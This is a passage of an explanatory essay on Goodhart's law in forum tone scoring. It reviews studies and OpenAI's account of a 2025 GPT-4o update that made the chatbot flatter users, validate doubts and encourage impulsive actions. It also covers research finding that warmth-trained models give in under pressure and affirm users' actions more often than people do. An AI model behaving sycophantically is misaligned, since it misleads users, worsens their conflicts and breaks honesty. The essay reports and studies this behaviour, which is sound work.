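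Their results also give some evidence against using a warm style everywhere. In the second experiment, they compared warm replies with an adaptive style that was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong and warm for emotional support. One test measured whether a model under pressure contradicted what it had otherwise indicated was true. Warm training lowered all three models' honesty scores on this test, and the adaptive style did better than the warm style for each one.

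The sycophancy test couldn't reveal much additional harm from warmth because the original Llama model already gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time. The adaptive style lowered this to about 90%, but the model would still seldom correct a user's false belief.

Shi and colleagues also checked the software that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to measure warmth. It compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". When people judged which of two answers was more empathetic, its scores matched their choice only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues had separately confirmed with human raters that their trained models seemed warmer, so their experiment doesn't depend on this score. But a developer who optimised for the score alone could end up with a model that people find less caring.

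Better training examples may avoid some of the trade-off. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful answers, a change Ibrahim and colleagues had not found on their test. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. The resulting models stayed warm but gave in less often. Ordinary friendly conversations contain few examples of refusing someone kindly, so a model has little opportunity to learn how.

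### When approval becomes the reward

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

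According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People can click thumbs-up because an answer is useful or because it agrees with them, and the button doesn't record which.

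The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

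This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't verify how much each change contributed. But the company had little reason to invent the part about overruling its testers. The trial results had the same weakness as the reward, since both measured whether users were pleased.

Sycophancy continued after that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared models with people. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how such answers affect people.

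Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A Weirside member who asks an assistant whether they were too hard on Dan could have a civil conversation with it and treat Dan worse afterwards. Neither a tone score for the assistant's replies nor a user satisfaction survey would detect this.

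Measurements of sycophancy also differ on which models are worst. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which users repeatedly challenged ten models about medical questions. The study ranked the models differently from an earlier test. A model may stick to its answer about a drug dose and still tell people that they handled an argument well, so a single sycophancy score could hide the difference.

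### Courtesy that costs nothing

People also use language models to make their own messages sound polite. An early form was the suggested reply, a short ready-made answer the sender can choose with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which pairs of people discussed a topic by text message and the researchers randomly varied whether they received suggestions.

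The suggestions made people write faster and use more positive language. Participants also felt closer to partners who used more suggestions and considered those partners more cooperative. But participants who suspected that their partner was using suggestions rated that partner lower. The suspicion may not have caused the lower rating, because participants formed it themselves and a partner who seemed cold may have prompted both.

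The benefit could shrink once everyone knows that courtesy is easy to produce. Suppose a careful apology takes 10 minutes for someone who means it and 30 minutes for someone who doesn't, and both would spend up to 20 minutes to be forgiven. Only the sincere person writes one, so the reader can treat the apology as a sign of sincerity. If an assistant reduces the time to one minute for both, both will send an apology, and the reader can no longer use it to tell them apart.

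In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this pattern in cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online labour market. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose letters were tailored to the job, but afterwards they weren't. In a simulation where letters carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than before.

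A tailored letter isn't the same as a polite one, though both traditionally showed that the writer had made an effort. The hiring figures also depend on the simulation's assumptions. Employers became willing to pay less for tailoring, which is more direct evidence that they stopped relying on it.

There is some evidence that readers doubt a courteous message when they know AI wrote much of it. Cardon and Coman (2025), in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, surveyed about 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages. When a supervisor had used little AI assistance, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the assistance was heavy. The participants knew how much help the writer had received. Readers usually don't, so they may become somewhat suspicious of every polished message, including those that someone spent half an hour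 writing.

Courtesy that takes little effort to write can still be useful. A person writing in a second language, or one who tends to sound harsher than they intend, can use an assistant to convey respect they really feel. The reader then gets a more accurate impression of the writer's attitude.

At Weirside, an assistant could make the comment about the flood money courteous in a second, and it could do the same for comments by the member who wants tenants out of the town's debates. If most members used it, nearly every comment might score above 90. The remaining differences in score would mainly reflect who had switched the assistant off.

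## Ways of measuring tone that hold up better

If nearly every comment at Weirside scores above 90, its owners need another way to find out how members treat each other. The most direct one is to have people read some of the comments.

### Readers who don't see the score

An independent measure that nobody is rewarded for changing can reveal all four Goodhart mechanisms by showing when the score diverges from the goal, but it doesn't prevent them.

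Suppose Weirside's average has climbed from 61 to 74 since the owners introduced the badge, and they want to know how much of the rise is real.

1. They draw 400 comments at random from the month before the badge and 400 from the latest month. They mix them and remove names, dates and scores.
2. Three readers from outside the forum see each comment with the thread above it. They judge separately whether it treats the other person with respect and whether it offers a reason, a fact or a correction. The majority decides.
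3. The owners use the older sample to work out what 13 points ought to mean. In that sample, each extra point of score went with a 1.2-point higher percentage of comments that readers found respectful. A rise of 13 points should therefore add about 16 percentage points.

| | Before the badge | Latest month |
|---|---|---|
| Average tone score | 61 | 74 |
| Respectful share predicted from the score | 72% | 88% |
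| Respectful share according to readers | 72% | 75% |
| Comments with a reason, fact or correction | 41% | 30% |

With samples of this size, the 3-point rise in respectful comments has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the badge may have helped a little or not at all. The improvement is much smaller than the score implies, which means the score has become a worse measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. The 11-point fall in reasons and corrections is a separate problem, closer to Campbell's law, because the conversation itself has got worse. The margin of error for that fall is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of some other change in the town at the same time.

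At a minute each, the 2,400 readings take 40 hours. Weirside could save time by reading only the comments its software flags, but it would miss the hostile ones that score well. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) describes a sensible arrangement at The New York Times, where software estimates how likely the moderators are to reject each comment, and the moderators read samples from different parts of the range of estimates.

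### A floor instead of a target

Extremal Goodhart causes harm at the top of the scale, so one remedy is to stop acting on score differences there. Weirside would drop the badge and the comment of the week, and use the score only to hold comments below 20 for a moderator. Members would gain nothing by raising a comment's score from 70 to 95. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of a sales bonus for reaching a fixed number, which is less likely to make staff pester customers than a reward for every extra sale.

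Many forums already use tone scores this way. The forum software maker Discourse offered a Perspective plugin whose instructions suggest asking writers to reconsider a comment at a toxicity score of about 0.85 and alerting moderators at about 0.9. The lower threshold for the warning gives people a chance to revise a comment before a moderator gets involved.

The drawback is that people may treat a limit as a target. Manheim cites rules that cap airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may now work more than before. Hostile members at Weirside would likewise learn from a floor how rude they can be. A floor also wouldn't catch a baiting question that scores 91, so moderators should use the time they save on borderline wording to read threads.

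### Measures that are hard to move together

Using several measures reduces regressional Goodhart if their errors differ. In the earlier model, where a comment's score was its value plus an equally variable error, the top 5% of comments averaged 1.46 on the goal. If Weirside averages two such scores with unrelated errors, the error variance halves and the figure rises to 1.68. If the errors have a 0.8 correlation, it rises only to 1.50.

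A second toxicity classifier may therefore add little. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so the two are likely to make many of the same mistakes. It would be better to pair a tone score with a measure that flattery can't improve, such as the share of direct questions that get an answer. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on all the tests.

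Reporting the measures separately is usually better than combining them into one number. Rajadesingan compared New York Times comments on eight qualities, including coherence and substance, from before and after the newspaper introduced AI-assisted moderation. The overall differences were minimal, but comments in some sections changed, especially in how inflammatory they were. A single average would have hidden those changes. The study covers only published comments, so it can't show whether the software wrongly rejected good ones.

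Each added measure also gives the owners something else to check for gaming, and members may not know which one to care about.

### Secrecy, late choices and random audits

People can't easily write for a measure they don't know. Manheim recommends secrecy where people understand the goal anyway, as with exam questions. Secrecy makes adversarial Goodhart harder but doesn't fix regressional or extremal errors. Because secrets leak, Manheim suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it. Weirside's members, for example, could work out the formula by seeing which comments reach the top.

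The owners could instead choose the measure after members have written their comments, but they could then pick whichever one favours their friends. To guard against this, Manheim suggests publishing a list of possible measures beforehand and later choosing only which ones count or how much, preferably through an uninvolved third party. Weirside could also draw two of five published measures by lottery each quarter. If a member worked on only one of the five, it would have a 40% chance of counting.

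Users have a reasonable claim to know the rules, though. In the *Thread With Caution* survey, 49% of participants named more transparency among the most important improvements to the tool they had tried. One complained of having to rethink a whole statement without learning why the new version was better. The claim is stronger when a forum removes comments or bans people, because people can't contest a decision made under a rule they can't see.

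Random audits avoid most of this conflict. Weirside can publish its rules in full and keep secret only which comments it will check. If moderators read a random 5% of comments in context, whatever their scores, there is a 95% chance that they will read at least one of 60 courteous but hostile comments from the same person. A single comment might look innocent, so the moderator would also need to read that person's other comments to the same neighbour.

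### Ratings that stay private

Secrecy can also protect the people who give ratings. On the online labour market, private ratings were more critical than public ones, but they began to rise once the platform published their averages. Weirside could ask members each month how others had treated them and publish only a forum-wide figure, so that nobody would worry about harming a neighbour's reputation.

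The drawback is that members can't use the ratings to decide whom to trust, and someone with an unfair rating can't answer it. Owners may also be tempted to use the data for something else later. Manheim describes a UK reading check for Year 1 pupils meant to find children who needed help. Officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools. A promise of privacy at Weirside would have to bind future owners too.

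### What the other person does next

In causal Goodhart, people's wording changes without the attitude that used to produce it. A forum can partly get around this by measuring how replies affect the people who receive them, such as whether a newcomer answers a blunt reply and still posts a month later. Researchers studying toxic comments on Wikipedia used activity in this way, and the Twitter trial counted offensive replies from people outside the experiment.

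The outcome has to be specific. Counting replies would reward quarrels, because toxic conversations on Twitter tend to produce larger and deeper reply trees, according to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Measuring time spent on the site has the same problem. Even a reply from the person addressed can be a bad sign if they have already answered the same polite demand for evidence many times.

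Outcomes are also slow and noisy. Suppose 40% of newcomers normally return within a month, and a new rule lowers this to 35%. The owners would need nearly 1,500 newcomers with the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large site could get that many in a day, but a town forum might need years.

### Warnings about where a conversation is heading

A forum can also warn people that a conversation may turn uncivil instead of grading their comments. *Thread With Caution* tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate, with a browser extension called ConvoWizard. The extension estimates the chance that the next comment in a thread will be uncivil, based on past threads in which moderators removed comments. Someone about to reply sees a warning if the estimate is above 0.55. A second panel rates the draft every five seconds, turning red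 if the draft would raise the tension and green if it would lower it.

In the survey after the first month, 54% of participants said the warnings had kept them from posting something they would have regretted. In the randomised phase that followed, the tool was active on about half of the posts each participant replied to. The researchers compared 334 matched pairs of drafts. In tense conversations, people with the tool spent 190 seconds on a draft, compared with 174 without it, and 20% of their sentences were questions, compared with 15%.

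The estimated risk also tended to fall slightly as participants wrote with the tool, and rose slightly without it. In calm conversations, however, the risk fell more without the tool. All these effects are small, and only 14 volunteers completed the randomised phase. The study didn't measure whether the conversations turned out better. False alarms were a common problem for 62% of those surveyed.

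The panel warning about the thread describes what happened before the person started typing, so they can't improve it by rewording their reply. The panel about the draft is a live tone score, and some participants treated it as one. One wrote, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided the word "you" and other words that the program seemed to pick up, without changing the substance. The experiment always switched both panels on or off together, so it can't show whether the thread warning would work alone. Testing it alone would be worthwhile because it is harder to game.

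### Approval from both sides

Weirside's homeowners and tenants often disagree, so a comment that both groups value probably does more than please one side. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) gives the simplest rule for finding such comments, which is to rank each statement by the lowest agreement rate it receives in any group. The paper applied this rule to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

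Suppose 80% of Weirside's voters are homeowners and the rest are tenants. If 95% of homeowners and 30% of tenants approve of one comment, it gets 82% approval overall. If 65% of homeowners and 60% of tenants approve of another, it gets 64%. A simple vote ranks the first comment higher even though it is more divisive. Under the cross-group rule, the first comment scores 30 and the second scores 60.

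The best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An early version, called Birdwatch, published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", which left it open to coordinated voting. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this with a model that predicts each rating:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

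Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is the rater's leniency, and f(rater) and f(note) are positions on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that shared opinions can't explain. The basic rule is to publish a note if i(note) is above 0.4 and f(note) is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and no rater is unusually lenient. Nine raters at 0.5 on the viewpoint scale give a note 1 for "helpful", and one rater at −0.5 gives it 0. With 90% approval, the note would have passed the old rule. The model fits these ratings with an i(note) of 0.3 and an f(note) of 1 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0), so the note fails both conditions.

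Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, found that people of different political views considered the selected notes more helpful than those chosen by the old rule. People who saw the notes were also less likely to share the misleading posts. These results concern fact-checking, so they don't show that the method would select civil comments. One of the ranking methods that Stray and colleagues tested on live feeds applied a similar idea to ordinary posts.

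The method makes adversarial Goodhart harder, because votes from one side aren't enough. It also needn't penalise disagreement, since a tenant can find a landlord's objection useful without agreeing with it. *Bridging Systems* (2023) stresses that the aim is to promote valuable kinds of conflict rather than remove it. It describes approval across groups as a rough signal that needs checking against that aim.

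*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vague statements have an advantage, using four sets of statements from Pol.is, an online tool where people vote on each other's opinions. More ambiguous statements did no better across groups, and sometimes did worse. Members competing for the top place at Weirside might still try vagueness, but the evidence so far suggests it wouldn't help them much.

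Manipulation is a more serious weakness. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters could block helpful notes they targeted. If about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they found helpful, the system published no helpful notes, even though these raters weren't coordinating. The filter meant to remove unreliable raters compares them with a consensus they have already shifted. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that coordinated groups can also create a false appearance of agreement across viewpoints, and X has since introduced countermeasures.

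The system can also fail when everyone is honest. Truong and colleagues simulated it with ratings as sparse as the real ones, and it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every condition. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated everything, that share was 1.3%. Weirside would therefore do better to ask a mixed group of members to rate the same few comments than to collect scattered votes on all of them. It should also expect delays. On X, only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 were ever published, after an average of 26 hours.

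### What comes after Perspective

Jigsaw offers no direct help to forums that have to replace Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor, aimed mainly at researchers.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the exact version behind every result |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Context | Consider who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
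| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how much people agree |
| Languages | Report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Stay separate from vendors and from anything it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, data and rating instructions to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous audits and publish the findings and fixes |
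| Sustainability | Spread its funding so that no single withdrawal ends it |

Independence matters most for Goodhart's law, because it would stop the same tool from both shaping a language model and grading it. Some of the other requirements have drawbacks. Scoring in context means collecting more personal data about writers and their targets. An open scoring model lets anyone test hostile drafts privately until one passes, so a forum that relies on secrecy can't also be fully transparent.

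According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of categories, and its underlying model can change while the name stays the same. "Guard" models such as Llama Guard are more flexible because they accept a written policy, but a small change to the policy creates a different measure, and users seldom track versions.

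Forums are moving to language models anyway. Discourse has been directing customers who used its Perspective plugin to automated workflows that use what it calls Decision models, and it includes these models in every hosting plan. Its staff say the AI tools can adapt to each community. That is an advantage over applying one definition to every forum, but each forum then has to test its own settings. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, found that models' errors depended on how categories were defined. It recommends specific definitions, examples and calibrated thresholds.

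Publishers seem to have said less publicly about their plans. Logora's *Why generic toxicity models fail on opinion pieces* promotes a model tuned to press comments and reports that the newspaper Milenio approved about 60% of contributions before adopting it and 80% to 85% afterwards. Logora, which sells the service, presents this as evidence of better comments, but a more lenient filter would also raise the approval rate. Readers would have to judge a sample of the newly approved comments to tell which explanation is right.

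A forum that still has access to Perspective can make switching tools easier by scoring a few thousand old comments with both Perspective and its replacement before Perspective closes at the end of December. A threshold of 0.8 on Perspective may correspond to 0.6 or 0.95 on the new tool, and after the closure nobody will be able to compare the two on new comments.

### The objection that every remedy is another proxy

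Human readers have prejudices, newcomers stay or leave for many reasons, and raters can pretend to disagree with their friends. Each remedy replaces one imperfect measure with another, and Goodhart's law applies to the new one too. Manheim accepts that good design won't make metrics impossible to exploit.

Proxies differ in how easily people can move them and how soon anyone notices when they fail, so a realistic aim is to choose measures that fail more slowly and more visibly. A member can raise a tone score in seconds by adding thanks, but to raise the share of newcomers who return, somebody has to change how newcomers experience the forum. With only the tone score, Weirside's owners would take a rise from 61 to 74 as a success. If they also had the readers' verdict, they would know within weeks that something was wrong.

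The advantage disappears if the owners start rewarding good results on the check. If Weirside paid its moderators according to the readers' verdicts, the moderators would have a reason to recruit lenient readers. Manheim recommends imagining such tricks before introducing a measure, and setting a date to review it. The owners could also decide in advance what would make them drop the tone score, such as two audits in a row in which the score rose but the readers saw no improvement.

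Manheim adds that it is sometimes better not to use a metric at all. Weirside receives 10,000 comments a month, or about 330 a day. At 20 seconds per comment, two volunteers could read all of them in just under an hour a day each.
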